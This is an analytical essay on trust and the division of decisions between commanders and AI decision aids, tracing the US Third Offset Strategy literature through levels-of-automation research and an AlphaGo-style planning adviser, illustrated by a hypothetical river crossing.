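# Human-machine decision making and trust in military command: the Third Offset literature and what followed

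## The Third Offset Strategy and its writings on command

The Third Offset Strategy was a United States defence initiative that ran from 2014 to 2018 and aimed to counter the military gains of China and Russia, chiefly with artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines. Much of it concerned weapons, but its planners also expected software to help commanders understand a battle and choose a plan faster than an opponent could. Officers, officials and scholars then wrote about which parts of a decision a machine should take, when its advice deserves trust, and who is responsible for the result. The initiative's vocabulary is still in use. In a paper on human-machine teaming, the think tank SCSP (2024) urged the British and American militaries to pair people with machines as part of "a broader offset strategy".

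### The first two offsets

An article in Small Wars Journal defines an offset strategy, roughly, as an attempt by a country that cannot match a rival's strength to shift the competition to an area where it has the advantage. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies, and President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy. His administration relied on nuclear weapons instead, including small ones for use on the battlefield. The threat to use them became less believable as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal, because a limited strike might now lead to a general nuclear war.

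The second offset began in the 1970s with a search for conventional weapons accurate enough to be used in place of nuclear ones. Soviet commanders planned to attack in successive waves and were willing to lose the first. Guided munitions, stealth aircraft and long-range sensors would let NATO destroy the later waves before they reached the front. The Pentagon demonstrated the idea in 1977 under the name Assault Breaker, and the US Army based a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, on it.

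Robert Work, the retired Marine colonel who led the third offset as deputy secretary of defense, often told this history and drew confidence from it, saying "We know it works." *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's joint history office, is more reserved. Nobody in the 1950s spoke of a "first offset". The Soviet attack that both strategies were meant to defeat never came, and the Iraqi army that American precision weapons helped to beat in 1991 was a far weaker opponent. The United States twice bet on technology and deterrence held, but it is unknown whether the weapons would have won the war they were built for.

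### The problem in 2014 and Work's five building blocks

By 2014 the American advantage in guided weapons was shrinking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017), Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that year that the United States could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace for granted. The specific worry was "anti-access/area denial", the use of long-range missiles and air defences that could keep American forces out of a region or make fighting there very dangerous.

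*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech given at the Center for a New American Security on 14 December 2015, split this into three operational problems. American forces would have to break into a theatre under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, fight an equally advanced opponent inside it, and do both under heavy cyber and electronic attack. Work also described eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported that concentrated artillery struck them within minutes of their coming up on the radio. A commander whose headquarters can be found in minutes has a strong reason to decide quickly, so the general problem of the offset is also a problem of command.

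Work's answer had five parts:

- Autonomous deep learning systems, meaning software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. They would give early warning, and would take over defence against missiles and cyberattacks where people react too slowly.
- Human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people make decisions. One of his examples was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which gathers information from all around the aircraft and shows it on the pilot's visor; another came from chess.
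- Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons for soldiers.
- Human-machine combat teaming, in which people and unmanned systems carry out operations together, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already did.
- Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, hardened to keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

The distinction between collaboration, which ends in a person's decision, and combat teaming, which ends in a joint action, matters most for command. Work gave an example of how the parts would connect. A force fires seven missiles at a group of ships, and one flies high to observe the ships' defenses. When it detects something new, it reports this over a network to a learning machine, which works out a response. The mission commander then adjusts the next salvo with the machine's advice. Nearly everything in this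 chain is automatic, but at the collaboration step a person chooses.

Robert Work held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he accepted an exception for machines that protect people under attack. He cited Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically calculates which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and can be ignored.

The sums were small by Pentagon standards. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Sadler (2016) put the request at $18 billion over five years, of which $3 billion was for teaming people with machines. The $3.6 billion for 2017 was less than one per cent of that year's defence budget.

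### The basic terms, at a river crossing

Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, must cross a river by dawn. The northern crossing has a standing bridge but is within range of enemy guns. The southern crossing is out of range, but engineers would have to build a floating bridge there, so crossing would take six hours longer. Each option is a course of action, or candidate plan. The staff, the officers who plan on the commander's behalf, compare these plans before the commander chooses one. A program that estimates losses and delays at each site, or recommends one of them, is a decision support system. The staff's use of that program is an example of human-machine collaboration, while sending drones to scout the far bank alongside the leading company would be an example of combat teaming.

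Autonomy is the independence that people grant a system to plan and decide within a mission. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defines it as the result of delegating a decision to an entity within set boundaries. A program that checks by a fixed rule whether a bridge will bear a tank is automated but not autonomous. One that writes its own crossing plans and chooses among them has some autonomy, even though it is only software. The Board called this "autonomy at rest" and used "autonomy in motion" for robots and vehicles. A human is in the loop if the commander must approve each order before it goes out, and on the loop if the program issues orders while the commander supervises and can step in.

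If the program recommends the northern bridge, trust is the commander's willingness to depend on that advice when an error could do serious harm. Trustworthiness is how far the program deserves that trust under stated conditions. Its estimates may be good in dry weather and poor in a flood. Reliance is the commander's actual use of the advice, which can differ from trust, since an officer who distrusts the program may follow it anyway for lack of time. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the program's real reliability. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the northern route despite a patrol's report that the bridge is damaged, or without sending a patrol to check.

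Two older military ideas also recur in the literature. The OODA loop, devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, describes fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. Mission command is the doctrine of stating an intent and letting subordinates choose how to fulfil it. Under this doctrine, the brigade commander would say that the force must be across by dawn, explain why, and let each battalion work out its own approach.

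### Who wrote about command, and why

In November 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems limiting wider use of autonomy. The Board's June 2016 report treats trust as the central issue and command as one of the most contentious applications. The Board noted that planning an air campaign often took several days, from setting objectives through choosing targets to flying the missions. Software could update such plans far sooner, but only if it could explain its recommendations in terms that commanders understood.

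The Board was cautious about how close this was. It thought machines would probably be able to generate and prune options in the near term, and that judgment and intuition might come in the long term. It included autonomous planning of air operations among its "stretch problems", challenges meant to advance immature technology. Those estimates date from 2016, and the technology has advanced considerably since then.

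Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force officer on exchange at US Air Force headquarters, argued in *Autonomy and the Future Force* that Work's five blocks were incomplete because they sorted machines by whether they think or act and left out how predictable their surroundings are. He proposed a chart with two axes, one running from mental to manual tasks and the other from unique to repetitive ones. People can supervise lightly when the task repeats and the setting is stable, because they can be confident of the outcome, but they are less confident and need to supervise more when the machine is close to an enemy who reacts. His example of collaboration was a digital planner that follows every air mission and offers the air commander alternative courses of action for the next day.

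Under this scheme, the river crossing is a hard case because it is a mental task, but the enemy on the far bank makes it nearly unique. Massie wanted commanders to extend mission command to machines, loosening restrictions gradually as they gained experience. One drawback he pointed out is that a person who must be ready to take over from a machine needs all the skill and awareness the job would demand without it. The chart is based on deduction and examples, with no measurements of how officers behave, so it is better read as a set of hypotheses.

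The broadest treatment is *Closer Than You Think*, edited by Samuel R. White Jr. and published by the US Army War College in October 2017. Students and faculty of the college's Future Seminar researched it over six months to help the Army see what the Third Offset would mean for land warfare in 2035 to 2050. The views are the contributors' own, not official policy. Of the fourteen chapters, Eric Van Den Bosch's "Human-Machine Decision-Making and Trust", on how leaders come to trust machines, deals most directly with command. White placed it in the part on developing leaders, which treats trust as something the Army must teach its officers as well as something engineers must build.

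White's own summary is bolder than anything in Work's speech. He considered military use of AI inevitable because commercial profit would drive the technology and rivals would adopt it without restraint. He criticised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which he read as requiring a human in the loop, and suggested that in future a human might not be the best judge of whether to kill. His main evidence was the swarm, since nobody can direct tens of thousands of drones one by one. This is a fair point about swarms, but it depends on the number and speed of the machines. Most planning decisions involve neither to that degree, so the argument does not carry over easily to a staff with several hours to choose a crossing.

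By contrast, two naval authors, Biggs and Lee (2018), argued in *The Role of the Human Operator in the Third Offset Strategy*, an article for the Naval War College's journal, that the strategy's real goal should be better human performance, with useful results within ten or twenty years. Computers would process the information and people would make the critical decisions. They called trust the greatest challenge in human-machine teaming.

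In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, part of a book chapter he wrote after leaving office, Work returned to planning. Decision aids would help to develop courses of action "for a commander's review and consideration". He acknowledged that machines, like people, would make mistakes in combat. He asked that they decide faster than a human would and do no worse, in which case the whole force would gain tempo. This is a sensible standard for a force that makes thousands of decisions, but it is less help to a brigade commander who has a single recommendation and needs to know whether it is a bad one.

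Apart from the RAND history, all of these texts are arguments, forecasts or recommendations, and most come from people inside the institution they hoped to change. They are good evidence of what officers and officials expected and feared, but those expectations have to be checked against evidence from experiments and wars.

### What the initiative achieved

Robert Work promoted the Third Offset through a panel of senior officials and a working group called the Breakfast Club. Gentile and colleagues write that the reception was cool at first. Many officials thought they had heard the same ideas before under other names, and the armed services feared that new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

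The panel supervised three demonstration projects. The first used AI to speed up the analysis of satellite images, to help defend against North Korean missiles. The second set up a centre where the military and intelligence agencies shared information on space operations. The third, Project Maven, which Work announced in April 2017, used machine learning to sort drone footage for the campaign against the Islamic State. People often cite Maven as a success, although employee protests made Google unwilling to continue with it.

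In Boyd's terms, both AI projects helped analysts observe. As the RAND team describes them, none of the three projects drafted or compared plans for a commander. Some of the long-range research remains classified and may have gone further, but on the public record these projects did not test the kind of collaboration most central to the writings on command.

The Third Offset ended through changes of personnel. Work left in July 2017, and his successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once. The panel last met in June or July 2018. By then the 2018 National Defense Strategy had adopted much of the Third Offset's thinking. It named China and Russia as competitors and listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies.

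RAND therefore concludes that the initiative changed how the Pentagon thought about rival powers and brought it closer to Silicon Valley, but produced no set of capabilities that offset Chinese or Russian strength while it lasted. When the team finished its research in 2020, it was too early to say whether any would follow. The favourable findings rely on interviews with people who ran the initiative, several of whom pointed to the 2018 strategy as proof of their influence. The RAND team acknowledges that a direct link between the initiative and the strategy is impossible to show.

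### The questions left open

The Defense Science Board ended the first chapter of its study with a list of "difficult questions" its members had grappled with. Several are about keeping a technical lead or guarding against cyberattack. Four bear directly on command, and the literature of the time raised but did not settle them.

One question is how to test a system that changes each time someone uses it, and how to check that it is learning the right things. If the Army approved the crossing program in spring and it has since learned from forty exercises, the spring results describe an earlier version. The commander can no longer rely on those results as a reason to trust the program, and the screen may not show this.

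The Board also asked how the United States could compensate when adversaries had very different rules for lethal autonomous systems. If the enemy guns covering the northern bridge can fire without an officer's approval, a brigade that waits for its own officers' approval may lose time it cannot spare. White proposed loosening American restrictions. Work predicted that authoritarian states would favour full automation, and he counted on the skill of American personnel to beat it. Neither had evidence from a war between forces organised in these two ways.

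People might trust autonomous systems more if each carried a "black box" that could explain its actions. For example, a log might show that the program chose the northern bridge because it gave speed far more weight than exposure to fire. That would help an investigator afterwards, but it would help the commander only if it arrived in readable form before the decision. A log can also show that a program reasons badly, in which case it should lower trust. Increased trust is therefore a doubtful measure of whether the black box works.

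The last question on the list is whether the United States could become "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives" if autonomous systems save the lives of American personnel and of civilians. Sadler, a serving Navy captain who favoured the strategy, listed the same possibility among its risks, writing that the decision to wage war becomes easier when fewer of a country's own people die in it. He called this debatable and noted that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an international debate on it. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because the more reliably the machines spared American lives, the weaker this particular restraint on going to war would become.

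## Dividing a decision between commander and machine

Questions about testing, explanation and enemy rules are easier to answer for one part of a decision than for command as a whole. James Mancillas, a researcher on White's War College project, tried to separate the parts in chapter 7 of *Closer Than You Think*. He went through Boyd's OODA loop and asked what machines with high and low autonomy would do at each step, and what the armed forces would have to change to use either kind.

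Mancillas complained that the armed forces were collecting more data than people could process, and that supposedly autonomous systems still needed many people to maintain them and read their output. He concluded that AI would give the United States an advantage only if it had a larger part in the decision loop and commanders trusted it more to act without them. He chose Boyd's loop because it is simple and its steps roughly match what AI systems do, which he listed as perceiving, understanding, predicting and manipulating. His chapter relies on examples and contains no measurements.

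### Observing and orienting

Mancillas defines observation as scanning the surroundings and recognising events that might matter. A highly autonomous system may change its own scan pattern and perhaps choose its sensors and the vehicles that carry them. A system with low autonomy may still run complex analyses, but it cannot change the threshold at which it flags an event. Either way, the system signals that somebody should look further. Mancillas expected such systems to fit existing practice easily, because a field unit's report of enemy troops already goes up the chain without much analysis until a headquarters decides to act on it. Posts shared by soldiers and machines would be harder, since doctrine on where to put a sentry outpost, for instance, might have to allow for the machine's size, its communications and the safety of the soldiers beside it.

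He says little about the drawbacks at this step, but the river crossing illustrates them. Suppose one drone watches each site. A highly autonomous program detects fresh vehicle tracks in the north and sends both drones there. The brigade learns more about the northern bank, but the southern one goes unwatched, although no officer chose that. With low autonomy, each drone stays at its own site. The commander knows which ground the brigade is watching, but the northern drone might pass over the tracks only once.

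Orientation gives an observation its meaning and priority. Analysts may ignore a low-priority report, pool a moderate one with others and examine a high-priority one in detail. When data are plentiful and analysts few, much of what sensors collect never reaches the operational picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Software that can put data in context could clear this backlog. With high autonomy, it would set priorities itself, add and remove items, reconcile contradictory reports and change the "informational lenses" through which it interprets them. The picture would be as current as the data, but it might change so often that users could not follow it. With low autonomy, the software would keep to the lenses and priorities that its users or developers had fixed. The picture would be steady, but it might show users, as Mancillas put it, "what they want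 and expect to see".

At the crossing, intelligence officers reported yesterday that the enemy guns were within range of the northern bridge, but tonight's drone footage suggests they may have moved. The highly autonomous program removes the guns from the picture at nine o'clock, restores them at half past after a radio intercept, and moves them again at ten. A staff officer writing an order for the northern route has to start again each time. The program with low autonomy ranks confirmed reports above unconfirmed ones, so it leaves the guns where they were, and a staff that expected them there learns nothing new. The staff could reduce both problems by updating the picture only at set times and listing what has changed since the last version. Urgent changes would still have to come through at once, so someone would have to decide which changes count as urgent.

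Mancillas thought armed forces might need rules for framing information, much as they have rules of engagement for using force. He worried that a machine would apply these rules without question, whereas people tend to soften clumsy rules as they carry them out. A small change in the rules could then have unforeseen effects.

### Deciding

Mancillas splits the third step into developing courses of action, with forecasts of their results, and selecting one. Each part can have its own level of autonomy. A force might let software develop plans freely but give it little or no part in the selection. Work described something close to this after he left office.

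In that arrangement, the program might write a dozen plans for the brigade, including a feint in the north with the real crossing in the south, and leave the commander to choose. The commander gives up less control than if the program made the choice, but still gives up some, because plans the program discarded early are no longer available. Timothy Grayson, a former adviser to the Secretary of the Air Force, argues in a chapter of Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025) that applying AI tools to a bad set of options will speed up the decision only slightly and may not improve the outcome. The reverse arrangement, in which officers write the plans and software selects one, still draws on the staff's imagination. It also requires the commander to state in advance, in a form the software can use, how to weigh a six-hour delay against exposure to fire.

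Mancillas also sorts decisions by whether they follow rules or depend on values. A rules-based decision covers feasibility (do the means exist?) and suitability (would the plan achieve the aim?), but not acceptability or risk. His example is a cashier giving change, who can use large notes or small coins but must get the total right, and does not consider whether to short-change the customer. A values-based decision may also involve judging whether the result is acceptable and the risk worth taking, so it generally has more dimensions and some legal or moral side.

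When a brigade crosses a river, whether a bridge rated for sixty tonnes will bear a given tank is a rules-based question, but whether to accept more casualties in the north to arrive six hours sooner depends on values. Mancillas thought that tactical decisions tend to follow rules, while operational and strategic ones, which concern whole campaigns and wars, tend to involve values. The crossing is a tactical action, though, and its main choice is about lives and time, so the level of command seems a weak guide to which kind of decision a commander faces.

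This distinction led him to the unusual conclusion that a rules-based system always has a human in the loop, however autonomous it is, because people put their value judgments into its rules. He therefore proposed describing the human as either *active* or *embedded*. An active human is an operator or other outside agent who takes some responsibility for the value judgment. An embedded human is present only through judgments that engineers built into the system, and the engineers are responsible for those judgments.

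This is a useful reminder that a machine without an operator still applies somebody's values, but it is misleading as a description of control. An officer in the loop can see tonight's flood and refuse, whereas the engineer who decided three years ago that speed should count for twice as much as exposure cannot, and may never have imagined this river. If both count as humans in the loop, a fully automatic weapon could satisfy a requirement for human approval. The label also fits badly where software has learned from examples, because no engineer wrote down how speed should trade against exposure. Mancillas listed "emulation-based" systems as a possible further category but did not work out whose judgment they would embed.

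### Acting

Mancillas treats action as a reflex that follows a decision. The machine may act indirectly, by giving an operator its recommendation, or directly, by changing something in the physical world or a computer network. Its autonomy matters a great deal, but mainly when events depart from the forecast.

Mancillas illustrates this with an observation post. The decision to set it up rested on many details, including the route, the best location, the expected weather and the exact start time. A strict system would treat any difference from those details as voiding the decision and begin a new cycle, while a looser one would treat small differences as adjustments to a decision that still stands. The looser system will be faster because it need not go back for approval for each adjustment. In the extreme, the strict one would restart forever, since the world never matches a plan exactly.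 People rely largely on intuition, accepting some risk when the differences are small and reconsidering when they look large. Mancillas doubted that software, being more literal, could do the same, and he left designers to decide how large a change should restart the cycle.

Designers are poorly placed to settle it. Suppose the commander approves the northern bridge for two o'clock. Rain delays the column by fifteen minutes, and the program adjusts the timings. A damaged lane halves the flow of vehicles, and the program adjusts the timings again. It then moves the heaviest vehicles to the rear to make up time. Each change is small, but together they double the time the brigade spends within range of the guns, and the commander might well have chosen the south if the plan had looked like this at the start.

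Massie's idea of mission command for machines offers a better rule, under which a subordinate who approaches a superior's bounds must report and ask for guidance. The commander can base these bounds on the reasons for the plan instead of its details. The program could change routes and timings freely as long as no company spent more than twenty minutes in range of the guns and the last vehicle was across by dawn. If it forecast a breach of either limit, it would return the decision to the commander.

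The commander would also need to hear about changes within the limits. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation agency's design standard, similarly requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation.

### Value judgments in the filter

Mancillas discusses values only at the third step, but they already affect how software filters and ranks reports. Suppose a patrol sends an uncertain report that the northern bridge is damaged. The program estimates the probability of damage as *p* and must either show the report to the staff or file it. Showing a false report wastes an engineer team's time, a loss of *F*. Filing a true one sends tanks onto a weak bridge, a loss of *M*. To minimize expected loss, the program should show the report when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently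 when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 5 per cent if *M* is set at nineteen times *F*, and 20 per cent if *M* is set at only four times *F*. A report with a 10 per cent chance of being true reaches the staff under the first threshold but not the second. Data about bridges cannot determine the ratio of *M* to *F*, because it depends on how much risk the brigade will accept to save its engineers' time. Mancillas reserved such questions of acceptability and risk for values-based decisions.

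In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information and judgment as specifying payoffs, that is, how good or bad each result would be. On this definition *p* is a prediction, while *F* and *M* are judgments, even though they operate at the observing step. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect people to be needed in choosing which data to collect and which predictions to make, as well as in the final decision.

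Mancillas came near this when he compared information policy to rules of engagement. But he also wanted the Army to sort AI systems into standard categories when buying them, clearly separating rules-based from values-based processes. A program that only filters reports could then be labeled rules-based, although its filter can settle the choice of bridge before the commander sees a plan. Listing the value judgments at every step and recording who made each one would be safer. For the filter, that might mean showing the staff the threshold and letting them change it. Engineers would still determine the bridge's load rating.

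### Levels of automation, bounds and the enemy

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, had divided decision-making in a similar way much earlier. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. These correspond closely to observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system may analyse data automatically and still leave every choice to a person.

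They used a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which puts the commander in the loop. At level 6 it allows a person limited time to veto the action, which puts the commander on the loop. At level 10 it acts and ignores people. This scale is more exact than Mancillas's "high" and "low", which would give the same rating to a program that writes twelve plans without ranking them and one that writes a single plan and recommends it.

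The two schemes also differ in how they judge a division of work. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effects on the people using it, then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. Mancillas was mostly concerned with speed and the quality of the information, and paid little attention to the operator beyond the danger of a confusing picture. He added the question of whose values the machine applies.

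Massie ties the degree of autonomy to those bounds. The remotely piloted Reaper aircraft is at the low end of his range, because it responds directly to its operator and has no authority to decide anything. A system that ranks possible solutions and leaves the choice to an operator is in the middle, and a firewall that people switch on and leave alone is at the high end. His chart of tasks, unlike Mancillas's scheme and the 2000 model, also accounts for an enemy who reacts. The same route-planning program might be given wide bounds for supply trucks twenty kilometres behind the river and narrow ones for tanks within sight of the far bank, because the enemy there is trying to make its forecasts wrong. But Massie would let a Patriot air-defence battery fire on its own in a cleared zone even during an intense war, since the bounds there are clear, so nearness to the enemy is not decisive.

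A single scale from low to high automation may be a poor way to describe how a commander and a machine divide decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite an American aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with rigidly defined levels and then dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions in ways that do not form a hierarchy. The functions of a brigade's software probably would not form one either. A commander would learn more from a list of permissions, such as "may move the southern drone, may not delete a plan", than from a numbered level.

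### Cheaper prediction and the commander's judgment

Mancillas expected an advantage to come from machines that people trust to act alone. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect greater reliance on AI to make people more important in war. They treat modern AI as a cheaper and faster form of statistical prediction, which is only one part of a decision. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1959 that a real decision involves goals or values, some facts, and inferences drawn from both. When the price of one good falls, demand rises for the goods people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Cheaper prediction should therefore raise the value of good data and sound judgment, which both tend to be scarce in war.

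In their earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by these two ingredients:

- With plentiful data and clearly defined goals, as in logistics, machines can take over.
- With clear goals but sparse data, automation is dangerous, because a weapon may hit the wrong target.
- With plentiful data but difficult judgments, as in intelligence and planning, people and machines should work together.
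- With sparse data and difficult judgments, as in strategy and command, people have the advantage.

The river crossing involves several kinds of task. Scheduling fuel trucks suits a machine, while picking out targets on a smoke-covered bank is the sort of job automation gets wrong. Choosing between the two sites takes both the staff and the software. The enemy can also move a task from one kind to another. Once the program predicts well how the guns behave, the enemy has a reason to set up dummy guns, which would make the plentiful data unreliable.

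This is a serious objection to simply raising the machine's autonomy at each step, but Goldfarb and Lindsay partly agree with Mancillas. They accept automation where good data are plentiful and people can specify the judgment in advance, which Mancillas called an embedded human. They add a consequence for the organisation that he missed. Senior people tend to take over the judgments that can be written down beforehand, because one person can apply them everywhere through the machines. Judgments that depend on the case move down to junior people, who must make a new one with each prediction. If the brigade commander wrote a twenty-minute limit on exposure into the program, it would bind every battalion at once and take from the battalion commanders a choice that mission command normally leaves to them.

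According to the abstract of a theoretical paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex settings with many possible states, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it allows decisions to be automated. So the need for a commander's judgment could fall for some tasks and rise for others. A greater need for judgment would not make commanders better at it, and officers who receive forty forecasts an hour may have to judge more often with less thought each time.

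Language models have also made it harder to equate AI with prediction, because they now draft plans and argue about trade-offs in words, which looks much more like judgment than classifying an image does. Grayson, in Wright and colleagues, distinguished "closed world" problems, which have fixed options and a clear objective, as chess does, from "open world" problems, where even the objective may be vague. He saw only "tantalizing hints" that language models could handle open-world problems, and thought their apparent reasoning was something of a façade. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so his distinction is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

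The distinction is a better guide to who should settle the payoffs. In a foreword to the same book, the historian Lawrence Freedman writes that machines can describe a route to victory but cannot decide what counts as victory. A model could propose a definition of victory, or a number of casualties worth accepting to save six hours. But someone with the authority to risk those lives still has to adopt that number before the brigade can act on it, and this is as much a matter of command and law as of skill.

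### The work left to people

The human-factors objection applies to all schemes that divide a decision part by part between commander and machine. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and can impose new demands for coordination. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), written by its chief scientist's office, lists several such effects from about four decades of research and experience. Operators of automated systems lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The added complexity can increase their mental workload. Decision aids often slow decisions and improve accuracy less than their designers had hoped.

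If this is right, giving one step of a decision to a machine changes the next step. Staff officers who plot the enemy guns by hand know which positions are confirmed and which are guesses. If software plots the guns instead, the officers must choose a crossing without that knowledge or take time to recover it.

Having people and software develop options together, which seems the most natural compromise, also did badly in at least one experiment. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which used a dynamic control task, performance was significantly worse when people and the machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the selection lowered workload and improved awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This is some evidence against the usual military preference, which is to automate the drafting of options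 and leave the selection to people. However, the task had no enemy and no lives at stake, so the results concern mental load and give no reason to hand value judgments to a machine.

Automating one task can also improve a person's performance on the tasks still done by hand. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while tracking, monitoring and targeting. They always tracked and monitored by hand, but the targeting varied across three conditions. In the first, the pilot did all of it; in the second, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release of the weapon; in the third, the computer did all of it. The pilots made more tracking errors in the fully manual condition than in either automated one, and the two automated conditions also differed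 from each other. The sample was small, and flying differs from staff work. Still, the partly automated condition shows that a person can keep the decision to fire and have attention to spare for other tasks.

General predictions about these effects have been unreliable for experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a review that pooled eighteen experiments on degrees of automation and found that only four had participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to these four. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was strongly negative in one of the five experiments, perfectly positive in another and zero in the other three. They concluded that levels of automation predict little in such settings and that finer levels would probably not help. An army should therefore test each division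 of work with its own staffs and software before relying on it.

The economist Susan Athey said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) that it may sometimes be worth leaving people in charge even where the AI would decide better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention. The preferred approach in the U.S. Air Force study was "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task passes back and forth between people and software as conditions change. Both must then keep track of who has which task, according to the study.

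This affects the limits suggested for the crossing. A program that may adjust the plan freely until it reaches a limit will return the decision to the commander when the plan is already failing, perhaps with half the brigade on the bridge. The commander would then have to take over after hours of only watching a screen. A limit that triggers earlier, while the southern site is still usable, would interrupt the commander more often but leave them an alternative.

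## How a machine produces a recommended plan

If a program recommends the northern bridge, the commander has reason to ask how it produced that recommendation, because programs that plan in different ways also go wrong in different ways. In chapter 3 of *Closer Than You Think*, Charles Cain, another researcher on White's project, proposed building a strategy adviser that would work like AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that had recently beaten two leading professionals at the board game Go.

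IBM's Deep Blue won at chess by combining very fast calculation with a large stock of expert knowledge that people had programmed into it. Go, in which players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture each other's stones, has too many possible positions for that approach. AlphaGo learned from the games of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Cain thought AlphaGo's method could work for other decisions, given relevant historical data and a model in which to practise.

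### AlphaGo and Cain's three "minds"

Cain gave his adviser three "minds", and each corresponds to a part of AlphaGo:

- The experience mind would study history, doctrine and the choices of human strategists until it could recognise an expert move. In AlphaGo this is the policy network, which takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players.
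- The intuition mind would learn to tell a winning position from a losing one, given a goal that people specify. In AlphaGo this is the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on games the program played against itself.
- The forecasting mind would explore sequences of future events and recommend the next step. In AlphaGo this is the tree search, which tries out moves and replies and uses the two networks to decide which lines are worth following.

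The search repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The program uses the policy network to identify likely next moves from there. It evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from that position to the end, then updates the record of every move that led there.

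At each step, the most promising move is the one with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant the designers choose. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move that experts would often play but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

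Suppose Cain's adviser has run 100 simulations of the river crossing, with results between 0 for failure and 1 for success, and c set at 1:

| Plan | Q | P | Tries (n) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 0.56 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.085 | 0.645 |
| Cross in the south | 0.55 | 0.30 | 26 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Feint north, cross south | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.700 |

The feint has the worst average but the highest score, so the search tries it next. A poor result of 0.20 would lower the feint's average to 0.44 and its score to about 0.61, and the search would then try the plain southern crossing. A good result of 0.80 would raise the score to about 0.73, and the search would stay with the feint. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, because a high average from a few tries may be luck. Cain wrote that it chooses the move with the highest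 probability of winning, which is usually the same move.

The recommended plan depends a good deal on the experience mind. If past staffs had rarely used a feint, the policy network might give it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10. After four tries its score would be only 0.52, and the search would neglect it. The bonus grows with the total number of simulations, so a long enough search would eventually return to the feint. But a long search is only worth running in a fast and accurate simulator.

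### What Go supplies and war does not

A Go program can simulate a move exactly because the rules determine its effect, but a program planning the crossing needs a model of how fast engineers build a floating bridge under fire and how often the guns hit. Searching makes errors in that model more harmful, since the search looks for whatever scores well. If the simulated engineers work a third faster than real ones, the search will favor plans that rely heavily on engineers.

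Both Go players can see the whole board, but at the river some of the enemy guns may be dummies and others may be under camouflage. The program therefore has to plan against many possible positions at once and decide how much scouting is worth doing.

Go also ends with a score that both players accept. Cain left objectives to people and expected the adviser to adjust as they changed, but a value network learns during training what counts as winning. If a commander decided at midnight that saving tanks mattered more than arriving by dawn, the adviser would still be trained for the old goal.

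Finally, AlphaGo could easily play itself millions of times under the same rules as its real opponents. An army can fight the crossing millions of times only in its own simulator, against an enemy whose behavior follows the simulator's assumptions. Cain acknowledged that his approach needed a suitable model and that AI might struggle outside its experience. He treated the model as one of several ingredients, but building it is probably most of the work.

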